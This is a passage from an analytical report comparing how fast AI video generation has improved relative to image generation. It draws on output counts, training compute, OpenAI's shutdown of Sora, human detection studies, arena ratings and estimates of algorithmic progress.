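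OpenAI provides some evidence that isn't circular. It says that simple behaviours such as object permanence, where things continue to exist when out of view, emerged in the first Sora from scaling up compute. This deserves some weight because OpenAI knows how much compute it used, but it did not publish the figures, and companies that sell AI have reasons to emphasise scale. To test whether compute drives video quality, researchers need models whose developers report their chip-hours, such as Seaweed-7B, and there are only a handful of those.

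### Counting images and videos

Outputs are the closest match to Wright's cumulative production, and the data on them are better than the data on compute. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the cost of keeping generated content, reports that people made about 15 billion AI images in 2022 and 2023. Adobe's Firefly alone had passed 22 billion by early 2025. When OpenAI added its new image generator to ChatGPT in 2025, more than 130 million users made over 700 million images in the first week. By 2026, users were making roughly 80 million image requests a day, or about 29 billion a year.

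For video, Coignion and colleagues estimate 6.2 to 9.5 billion clips in 2026. They started with two services that they could measure themselves:

- OpenAI's Sora had a public feed, which they crawled for 54 days between February and April 2026. They recorded 3.3 million videos, equivalent to about 22 million a year, not counting private ones.
- HeyGen showed a running total of generated videos on its homepage. They sampled it about every five minutes for 90 days and found about 304,000 new videos a day, or 111 million a year.

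These measurements cover only about 133 million videos a year. The other six billion or so come from figures published by six companies, which the researchers converted to yearly rates. xAI's Grok Imagine accounts for 3.8 billion, more than everything else combined. The others are Google's Flow (660 million), Higgsfield (560 million), MiniMax (430 million), Kling (360 million) and Vidu (267 million). The upper figure of 9.5 billion also includes about 0.8 billion for a higher rate that xAI reported later, 0.8 billion for PixVerse, which does not say how it counts videos, 0.7 billion for Google's other video services and the researchers' guess of 1 billion for ByteDance's Seedance.

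The total depends heavily on how Grok Imagine's clips are counted. xAI reported 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, but the service makes about four versions for each request, so the total includes only a quarter of them. Counting every clip would bring the yearly total to more than 17 billion. Some company figures overlap because Higgsfield resells other companies' models, and several are rates from 2025 that may have risen since. Still, people were probably making billions of AI videos a year by 2026, within a factor of about five of the number of images.

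Experience with video is growing faster by this measure. Five video services had disclosed a total of roughly 2.7 billion videos by the end of 2025. Another 6.2 billion in 2026 would more than triple that stock, though this exaggerates the growth because the 2025 total omits Grok Imagine. For images, adding 29 billion to Firefly's 22 billion would slightly more than double the stock, and the actual growth would be smaller because the true stock was much larger than Firefly's. If Wright's law applies to the number of outputs, and learning rates are similar for images and videos, the cost of a video should now be falling faster than the cost of an image. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts from training compute.

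The amount of experience also depends on the unit used to count it. At 24 frames a second, there are about 40 times as many video frames as images from 2026. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so few people would count each one as a separate unit, but there is no obvious reason to count a five-second clip as exactly one unit either.

Cumulative training compute, the other possible measure of experience, is even less certain. Coignion and colleagues assume 20 to 40 training runs a year across the video industry, plus about three times that compute for experiments and failed runs. With 30 runs the size of Seaweed-7B's, the total would be about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, roughly a sixth of the compute for Grok 4. This estimate would be far too low if several companies now train video models with more than 10^25 FLOP each.

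### Why did OpenAI shut down Sora?

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the service for outside developers was due to end on 24 September. In *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, a company spokesperson told CBS News that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows".

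Generating a short video clip takes about 90 watt-hours, nearly 30 times as much energy as an image, according to measurements that Coignion and colleagues cite. The main reason is that the model compares every piece of a clip with every other piece, so doubling the length or the number of pixels can quadruple the compute this step needs. Coignion and colleagues calculate that an eight-second clip at 720p, a modest resolution, costs between $0.30 and $1.20 in chip rental. Their energy figures for the same clip range from 31 watt-hours for Veo 3, an efficient system, to 479 for HunyuanVideo-1.5, an open model.

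Sora's users did not pay enough to cover this. Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*, though *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives that figure as the daily loss. At the rental prices above, $1 million would pay for 0.8 to 3.3 million clips a day, but the crawl found only about 61,000 public ones. Either users kept most of their videos private, which is possible, or OpenAI was paying for many idle chips.

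Demand had also fallen. Axios reports that downloads were down 45% by January, and daily users had dropped to less than half of their peak of about a million. OpenAI needed more users late in 2025, but TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that it was then limiting free users to six videos a day because it was short of chips.

OpenAI also gave up its next video training run. The Sora team had proposed a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but the company balked at the cost and cancelled video generation altogether. Before the announcement, it had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to Spud, a new model for coding and business products. Such competition for chips could slow the growth in compute for video. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, which OpenAI could easily afford, but it could earn more by using the same chips for other products.

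Sora's closure was one company's decision, and it is better evidence about a free social app than about video generation in general. Kling's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to $240 million in December, so some customers pay for AI video. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that Google and xAI pressed ahead while OpenAI was cutting "server-intensive" side projects, and that OpenAI was by then considering bringing Sora back.

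## Has video generation improved more slowly than image generation did?

Most developers don't disclose how much compute their video generators use, but anyone can judge the quality of the clips. If the hypothesis is right, video should have taken longer than images to go from crude to convincing. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show this. Depending on which systems are used as the starting point, video took between one-third and four-thirds as long as images to reach the same level of realism. The measurements are also imprecise enough that these times could be off by a year or more.

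### Where to start the clock

An equivalent starting point for each technology could be the first system available to the public. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in mid-2022, and Runway opened its video generator, Gen-2, in mid-2023.

The starting point could also be the first system to attract wide attention, which was arguably DALL-E in January 2021 for images and Sora in February 2024 for video. This choice fits the hypothesis best because these systems define the starting scale. But it gives video a head start, since Sora's first clips were far more realistic than DALL-E's first pictures. Starting when each modality first reached the same quality would remove the head start, but it requires early test results, which are scarce for video. For research systems, the comparison is between the Berkeley diffusion model of mid-2020 and NÜWA in November 2021.

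One Useful Thing's *The recent history of AI in 32 otters* shows how much the choice of starting point matters. It compares the outputs of successive generators given the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi". Midjourney produced melted fur at the start of 2022, a photorealistic otter with a strange keyboard in 2023, and excellent photorealism by 2025. The video series runs from Runway's Gen-3 Alpha in July 2024 to Google's Veo 3 less than a year later. Video seems to have improved about three times as fast, but its series starts with the best generator of mid-2024 and omits the crude ones that came before.

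### Can people still spot AI images?

The most useful measure common to images and video is how well people can tell generated material from real. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) defines images as more photorealistic when people are worse at telling them from real ones. This avoids asking people whether a picture "looks real", which invites them to guess what the researcher wants to hear.

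The fall from 71% for early Midjourney to 54% for models released since 2025, which Das published with Luke Emberson in December 2026, is the best available series for images because it covers several generations of models. Other studies give single snapshots:

- Kamali and colleagues collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people on 450 generated images and 149 real photographs. The generated images came from Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of flaws in the image, how long people saw it, and whether a person had picked out the best images.
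- Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements from over 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes.
- The median score in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* was 60%. The test used art instead of photographs, and its author had thrown out AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands.

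Some evidence suggests that people were already near chance at detecting generated images much earlier. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) tested more than 3,000 people, who averaged below 50% accuracy on images. Kamali and colleagues also cite 2022 research in which people could not tell real faces from ones made by generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator. But close-ups of faces are easy to generate, and a system that makes convincing ones may fail badly on a crowd. The date when images became "indistinguishable" therefore depends on the subject as well as the model.

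### Can people still spot AI video?

Four recent studies tested people on clips from modern video generators, mostly without sound.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to Epoch's image study, with 973 US adults taking part in November 2025. Each person watched nine generated and nine real clips of everyday scenes, from a pool of 42. The generated clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney's video generator.

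In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 clips to 87 people. Half were real, and the rest were divided among three techniques. Veo 3 made clips from text alone, LTX Video animated a still image, and Wan VACE extended real footage beyond its original frame. Because each technique used a different model, the study can't separate the effect of the technique from that of the model.

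In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they watched five-second clips that showed no people. Veo 3.1 generated the AI clips from a text description and a frame of the matching real video.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested clips of a single person speaking in public, made by seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026.

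In the table, the catch rate is the share of generated clips that viewers flagged as generated. The last column is the average of the catch rate and the share of real clips that viewers recognised as real, so someone who guesses scores 50% on average.

| Study | Generator | Catch rate | Real clips recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62% | 63% | 62% |
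| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven generators | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, from text | 43% | 64% | 54% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Wan VACE | 49% | 64% | 57% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | LTX Video | 79% | 64% | 72% |

Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues did better than chance at spotting fake clips, although the researchers describe the catch rate of 52.6% as near chance. The viewers flagged only 24% of real clips, whereas random guessing would have flagged real and fake clips at the same rate. They were reluctant to call a clip fake, but they were usually right when they did. Their average accuracy across fake and real clips, 64%, is a fairer summary.

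Epoch's 54% for images may also be a catch rate, since the headline refers to how often people spot AI images. If so, people are guessing only if they also call about 54% of real photographs fake. The study by Xue and colleagues is the safest one to compare with it, because its viewers did almost equally well on generated and real clips, so both their catch rate and their overall accuracy are about 62%.

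An earlier study, *FakeParts* (2025), suggests that AI-generated video has become harder to detect. Its 80 participants each labelled 20 clips and were right 75.3% of the time. Clips from Google's Veo 2 were among the harder ones because their motion was more coherent. But many of the clips were real videos with only part of the picture altered, so the 75.3% isn't a clean measure of how well people could detect video from earlier generators. Shykula and colleagues made a better comparison by also testing people on two older kinds of deepfake, mostly altered faces. People caught 74.5% of one kind and 69.8% of the other, with similar accuracy on real clips.

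### How long did each modality take?

No large study shows video reaching the 54% that images have reached, so the comparison below uses 62%, which both have passed. Images reached 62% around the start of 2024, assuming that Epoch's 71% applies to mid-2022 and its 54% to mid-2025, with a steady fall in between. Video is assumed to have reached 62% in mid-2025, roughly when the generators tested by Xue and colleagues came out.

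| Starting point | Images | Video | Years for images to reach 62% | Years for video to reach 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research system | Berkeley diffusion model, mid-2020 | NÜWA, Nov 2021 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| First open to the public | Midjourney, mid-2022 | Gen-2, mid-2023 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| First to attract wide attention | DALL-E, Jan 2021 | Sora, Feb 2024 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| First at roughly 71–75% detection | Midjourney, mid-2022 | Veo 2, Dec 2024 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

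Video generation improved a third more slowly than image generation counting from public release, equally fast counting from research systems, and about twice as fast counting from the first famous system. The last comparison should be the fairest, but it is the least certain. It relies on the mixed clips in *FakeParts* for the starting level, which an earlier generator may already have reached. If the original Sora had reached it, video would have taken 1.4 years, almost the same as images, instead of 0.5.

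The comparison looks worse for video if images were already at chance by the end of 2023, as the cross-country study suggests. Images would then have taken at most a year and a half from Midjourney's public release. Video would have taken nearly two years from Gen-2, even if the Veo 3 result in *Synthetic Realities* is right and video reached 54% in May 2025.

The gaps between studies are also large compared with the gaps between modalities. Veo 3 scored 54% with one group of viewers, and its successor, Veo 3.1, scored 66% with another. Epoch's figures for images fell by nearly six percentage points a year, so a 12-point difference equals about two years of progress at that rate. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found an even wider spread between the generators they tested, all of which started from the first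 frame of a real video. Reviewers caught 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators but only 52.9% from closed ones. The rate was 45.1% for Kling and 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. An analyst could therefore conclude that detection of AI video fell to near chance in early 2026 or in some later year, depending on the generator chosen.

### What detection rates miss

Guessing alone gives a detection rate of 50%, so the curve for images has to flatten as it nears that level even if the images keep getting better. Comparing percentage points lost per year would therefore favour video at present, because its detection rate has further to fall. Comparing the time taken to reach the same level avoids this problem.

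Detection scores also depend on the form of the test. Researchers often measure detection by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the impressions that real and generated items make on viewers, in units of the variation in those impressions. A d′ of zero means viewers can't tell the two apart. The average in the study by Xue and colleagues was 0.66, which corresponds to about 63% accuracy when people judge one clip at a time. The same people should get about 68% if they see a real clip and a generated one and have to pick the fake, because they can compare the two. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers took a test of this kind on clips with sound and reliably identified the generated ones. This is consistent with the lower scores in the other studies, because the task was easier.

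A video also gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake than a photograph does. Suppose each second of a clip has a 5% chance of containing a visible error. A five-second clip would contain at least one error 23% of the time, and a one-minute clip 95% of the time. The clips in these studies mostly lasted between five and twelve seconds, so the results provide little evidence about longer ones. Viewers could do no better than chance at identifying a generator's five-second clips years before the same is true of its minute-long scenes.

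Viewers of video can also judge by physics, a cue that still images mostly lack. In the study by Shi and colleagues, viewers were right 70.8% of the time on laboratory-style scenes of physical events, such as a lit match going into a glass of water, but only 62.0% of the time on professional footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport. In one generated clip, a tennis ball slowly changed from green to brown, and the people who missed it had mostly been looking elsewhere.

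Testing AI videos without sound could make them seem either more or less convincing than they are. Veo 3 and Sora 2 generate sound along with the picture, and silent tests hide any errors in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outputs that combine video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. If they are also easier to detect than silent video, silent tests overstate how convincing AI videos are to ordinary viewers. Researchers also tend to choose the best clips, so typical output is probably easier to spot. The designers working with Sarfraz and colleagues made several candidates for each slot and kept the best, and Xue and colleagues screened their clips for realism.

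Detection accuracy also depends on the viewers, who change over time. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which Australian researchers trained people to recognise AI-generated faces by six characteristics, and some reached nearly perfect accuracy. So a score of 54% from untrained adults doesn't mean that the images contain no visible clues. People also become suspicious of real footage as they see more generated clips. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers took many real clips of natural scenery for AI and judged them correctly only 48% of the time. Lower accuracy can therefore come from warier viewers as well as better generators, so it isn't always evidence of progress in video generation.

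The best way to compare old and new generators is to show their output to the same viewers at the same time, mixed with the same real material. That way, nobody has to guess how viewers changed over the years.

### Can arena ratings settle it?

Public arenas measure preference instead of detection. A visitor sees two outputs made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. The arena turns thousands of these votes into ratings, often on the Elo scale from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that voters prefer the first is

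P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

P is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. In the original chess version, each result changes both players' ratings, and more surprising results change them more. A strong player gains little by beating a weak one and loses a lot if the weak one wins.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs an arena for video without sound. Shykula and colleagues list its ratings for their seven generators as of August 2026. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a match against Wan 2.2, the oldest of the seven.

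| Generator | Released | Rating | Chance of beating Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | Jul 2025 | 1,106 | – |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Nov 2025 | 1,016 | 37% |
| Wan 2.6 | Dec 2025 | 1,185 | 61% |
| Veo 3.1 | Jan 2026 | 1,213 | 65% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Jan 2026 | 1,221 | 66% |
| Kling 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 1,212 | 65% |
| LTX 2.3 | Mar 2026 | 1,120 | 52% |

Alibaba's Wan gained 79 points in five months between versions 2.2 and 2.6, although only 2.2 is open-source. The three leading generators, all from early 2026, are within nine points of each other, so voters would barely distinguish them. Because they were released within weeks of each other, their scores can't show whether progress at the top is slowing.

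These numbers can't be compared with ratings from an image arena, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero point. The image and video models have never competed with each other, and the voters and prompts were different.

Comparing ratings over time causes a similar problem. Suppose an arena keeps its average rating at 1,000 and has three models rated 900, 1,000 and 1,100. If a new model joins 400 points above the best of them, the arena has to lower every rating by 125 points to maintain the average. The former leader drops from 1,100 to 975, though the model itself hasn't changed. An analyst who recorded the top rating each year would see it rise from 1,100 to 1,375, a gain of 275 points instead of 400.

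Arenas can fix this by keeping some old models in the pool and holding one of their ratings constant. But a very old model is a poor reference point for new ones. At a gap of 800 points, the better model wins about 99% of the time, and a few careless votes can change the estimated gap considerably. Reliable ratings also need intermediate models, each close enough to its neighbours to win some votes against them. If both the image and video arenas had these, an analyst could compare how many points the leading models in each gained per year. The comparison would still assume that voters are equally consistent in both arenas. If people agree more about images than about videos, the same improvement would raise an image model's rating more.

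### Do automated scores avoid these problems?

Automated scores don't depend on how tired or suspicious viewers are, but they also lack a common unit for images and video. The standard score for images, the Fréchet inception distance, passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets of results are. The usual version for video does the same with a network that recognises actions. Because the networks differ, a 10% fall in one distance doesn't correspond to any particular fall in the other.

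Scores from fake-detection software mostly reflect whether a generator resembles the ones in the detector's training data, which limits their use for comparing image and video generation. Shykula and colleagues tested detectors trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so chance is 50%. One detector got 94.3% on a recent set of face swaps but 49.8% on the new clips. On the clips from closed-source generators it got 34.5%, so it usually rated the real footage as more suspicious. People scored above chance on the same collection, so they must have noticed something that the detector missed.

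These detectors are also fragile. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as people share it on social media, and the percentage of fakes that a group of specially trained detectors caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The generators hadn't improved, so a benchmark based on such detectors would have wrongly shown a large gain in realism.

### How much does extra compute improve video?

Under the hypothesis, compute drives quality, so video should get visibly better as developers use more of it. The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). The report compares clips generated at several points in training from the same prompts and random starting noise, so the differences come from training. It reports that quality "improves markedly as training compute increases".

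That is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show by how much. OpenAI attached no quality score to the clips, so nobody can calculate the gain per doubling or tell whether it was shrinking. The comparison also followed training as it progressed, but developers can use compute for a larger model or more data too, and the best balance can improve quality more than spending the same compute on longer training alone. Even at its largest scale, Sora got glass shattering wrong and didn't always show a bite mark after someone ate. Those failures fit Novikov's view that models master rare situations late, but a weakness in the method could cause the same failures.

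OpenAI built Sora as a diffusion transformer, a model trained to predict clean video from noise. The company cited earlier work showing that transformers scaled well for language, image recognition and image generation, and concluded that they scale for video too. But models can scale well at very different rates. A tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining error if the exponent is 0.32, but removes only about a third of it if the exponent is 0.17, the rough figure for language models.

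If developers disclosed their compute, Arena ratings could be used to estimate how much video models improve with each doubling. Wan 2.6 beat Wan 2.2 by 79 points. If, hypothetically, Alibaba used ten times as much compute for the newer model, the gain would be about 24 points per doubling. If it used only twice as much, the gain would be 79. Without the real figure, the return on compute could be almost anything. Doing the same calculation for image models, with known compute and ratings from a single arena, would show whether a doubling improves video less than images.

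The compute needed to make a clip is easier to measure, and it doesn't track quality closely. Shykula and colleagues timed three open-source generators on one Nvidia H200 chip. Wan 2.2 took about 33 minutes per clip, HunyuanVideo 1.5 took 12, and LTX 2.3 took three. LTX 2.3 also had the highest rating of the three, at 1,120 points. They timed a distilled version of LTX 2.3, which was trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, and the rating may be for the full version. Still, LTX 2.3 came out eight months after Wan 2.2 and cut computing time elevenfold with little or no loss of quality. Better chips couldn't have cut it that much in eight months.

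## Can better methods make up for slower growth in compute?

After a modality's training compute has caught up with the frontier, better methods could keep its effective compute growing at the old rate. In the worked example of catch-up, compute growth fell from 9.5x a year to 5x, so the yearly gain from better methods would have to be 1.9 times as large to compensate. Whether that is plausible depends on how fast methods already improve, and published estimates range from about 1.6x a year to about 60x. The estimates differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers measure different things.

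### Holding performance fixed

The best models are usually also the largest, so a list of top scores doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. The usual solution is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the right label was among AlexNet's top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks and counted the operations each one needed to match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as many operations. Over the seven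 years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year.

The 44x figure depends on when AlexNet's training counts as finished. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would reduce the gain to 30x. The rate of improvement also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

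*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a statistical model of ImageNet results to estimate that compute requirements halve every nine months, which is a reduction of about 2.5x a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of between 8x and 1.4x. These estimates are for recognising images, not generating video.

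### Estimates for language models

Language models have more data, but the estimates are no more precise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, because any single test soon becomes too easy. They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation includes several sizes built the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. The weak point is k, which is based on 12 models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and estimating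 it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x.

Other approaches mostly give lower figures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5x a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete, with an interval from 1.9x to 37x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models instead of training them, and finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5x to 10x a year, with better algorithms accounting for roughly 3x. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of this literature, Anson Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. His figure is higher than most published ones because it allows for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a trained model. Public data on that stage are too sparse for a proper estimate.

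### How much faster would methods have to improve?

The table applies the factor of 1.9 to several of these estimates. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level to fall by half.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Needed after catch-up | Halving time now | Halving time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 3.2x | 16 months | 7.2 months |
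| Image recognition, 2022 estimate | 2.5x | 4.8x | 9 months | 5.3 months |
| Language models, about 3x | 3x | 5.7x | 7.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Language models, single capability scale | 6x | 11x | 4.6 months | 3.4 months |
| Language models, Epoch's best guess | 10x | 19x | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |

In every row, methods would have to provide about one extra halving every 13 months. That is a large acceleration if methods improve at 2.5x a year, and a smaller one if they already improve at 10x a year. Reaching the frontier would not by itself cause this acceleration, which would have to come from more researchers, better tools or a new idea.

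Slower growth in compute reduces progress less than the table might suggest. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, a year of 9.5x compute growth adds 0.38 units of capability and a year of 5x growth adds 0.27, while better methods add about 0.30 in both cases. The total falls from 0.68 to 0.57, so progress slows by about 16%. If video responds to compute roughly as language models do, which nobody has established, starting at large scale would reduce its yearly progress by about a sixth.

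### Do better methods need more compute?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that the benefit of a better method can depend on the amount of compute, whereas the table treats the two as independent. They trained small language models using the transformer and the LSTM, the design it replaced. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP to needing 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

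The researchers then extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. On a log scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and a better split of compute between model size and data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute. Most of the other changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 2x each. These savings partly overlapped, so the changes together gave 7.9x rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

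This weakens the case that methods could make up for slower growth in compute. Between the two sizes quoted above, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If that held at larger scales, the advantage would grow 2.6x a year while compute grew 9.5x, and 2.0x a year once compute growth fell to 5x, with no new inventions in either case. Measured against the LSTM, new methods would have to make up a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.9. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how an analyst who compares every new model with a pre-transformer design will mistake what is mostly one invention, used at ever larger scale, for a steady flow of inventions.

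However, this result is extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion concerns. It depends on the measured slopes holding up to that scale.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* is more optimistic. It estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. But the compute needed to invent a method is different from the compute needed to benefit from it, so both findings could be right. For example, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1's largest model. Yet the most useful of DeepSeek-V3's innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms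 advance capabilities*.

Gains from better data may depend less on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a representative public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was only about 1.57x a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a similar 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less, because large models also have room to learn from mediocre text. Most of the collections they tested are also selections from the same web crawl, so the gains from better selection will run out eventually.

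### Catching up with something already done

The highest estimates measure how quickly others can match a capability that a leading model has already shown. This catch-up progress comes from better methods and is separate from catch-up growth in compute. It should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the target is reachable and can train on the leader's output. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger language model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute.

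Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (December 2025) gives the most striking estimate. It was published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of about a dozen score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 57x a year, which Scher rounds to 60x, while the median slope implies 16x. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

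The individual slopes range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. A slope can be misleadingly steep if the first model to reach a level was inefficient. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. When they tried this method, they got a median of 10x and a range of 2x to 400x, and they put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

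One critic argued that Scher's result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the claim but said that this was still a big change for two models to cause, and that such scattered results were a sign of a bad method. Scher replied that the exact number is uncertain but nearly all the slopes are well above 3x.

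Two further problems push the estimate up. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks in such indexes, and newer models spend more compute on each answer, which a count of training compute misses. The second problem appears in Scher's own check. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use because it writes so much more per answer. Scher and the critic ended up with fairly close forecasts. For the next year, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

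None of these figures can go in the table above, because the hypothesis is about how fast the best video models improve. A method that lets a small company match last year's best model doesn't improve the best model. Catch-up progress is much more relevant to how quickly good video generation becomes cheap.

### A video model on a small budget

*ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a ByteDance team built a video generator with 8 billion parameters on 256 AI chips in four weeks. Each chip performs at most 320 trillion operations a second, so the total can't exceed about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At the usual 30% of peak speed, it would be about 6 × 10^22. A second estimate, based on the team's published training schedule and six operations per parameter for each piece of a clip, is about 5 × 10^22. That is less than a tenth of the compute for Seaweed-7B, another ByteDance model,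 and between 1/25 and 1/170 of Movie Gen's, depending on which Movie Gen figure is right.

Most of the saving came from reusing an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The team kept its layers but replaced the component that compresses pictures with one that compresses video, taken from Alibaba's Wan 2.1, and added information about each piece's position in time. The swap made the model much worse at first, raising its Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) from 12.8 to 294.3. The distance fell to 27.8 after 200 training steps and to 13.05, almost its original value, after 1,600. The full schedule ran to about 140,000 steps, so preserving the model's knowledge of images took about 1% of the training.

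Compression matters more for video than for images because a clip has many more pieces to compare. The borrowed component merges about four frames into one and shrinks each frame eightfold in height and width. The model then groups the compressed frames into two-by-two blocks, each of which is one piece. A five-second clip of 125 frames at 768 by 432 pixels becomes about 41,000 pieces, or one for every thousand pixels. Without merging frames, there would be about four times as many pieces and 15 times as many comparisons.

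Because good video is scarce, the team also trained on images, using roughly 100 million images and 10 million clips. The images improved the look of individual frames but made the motion worse, so the team trained on video alone first and added images afterwards. Knowledge of images therefore transfers only partly to video, and models still have to learn movement from clips.

ContentV scored 85.14 on VBench, an automated test that covers 16 aspects of video quality, beating Tencent's HunyuanVideo and the open model CogVideoX. Wan 2.1 scored higher overall, though human judges slightly preferred ContentV. The automated scores may not be fully reliable. When the team first trained the model to score well with an automated judge, its scores rose steadily but the videos didn't visibly improve, so they switched to a different judge. The compute total also leaves out the image generator, Stable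 Diffusion 3.5 Large. If training it took no more than 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling its developer gave for Stable Diffusion 3, the combined total is still under a quarter of Seaweed-7B's.

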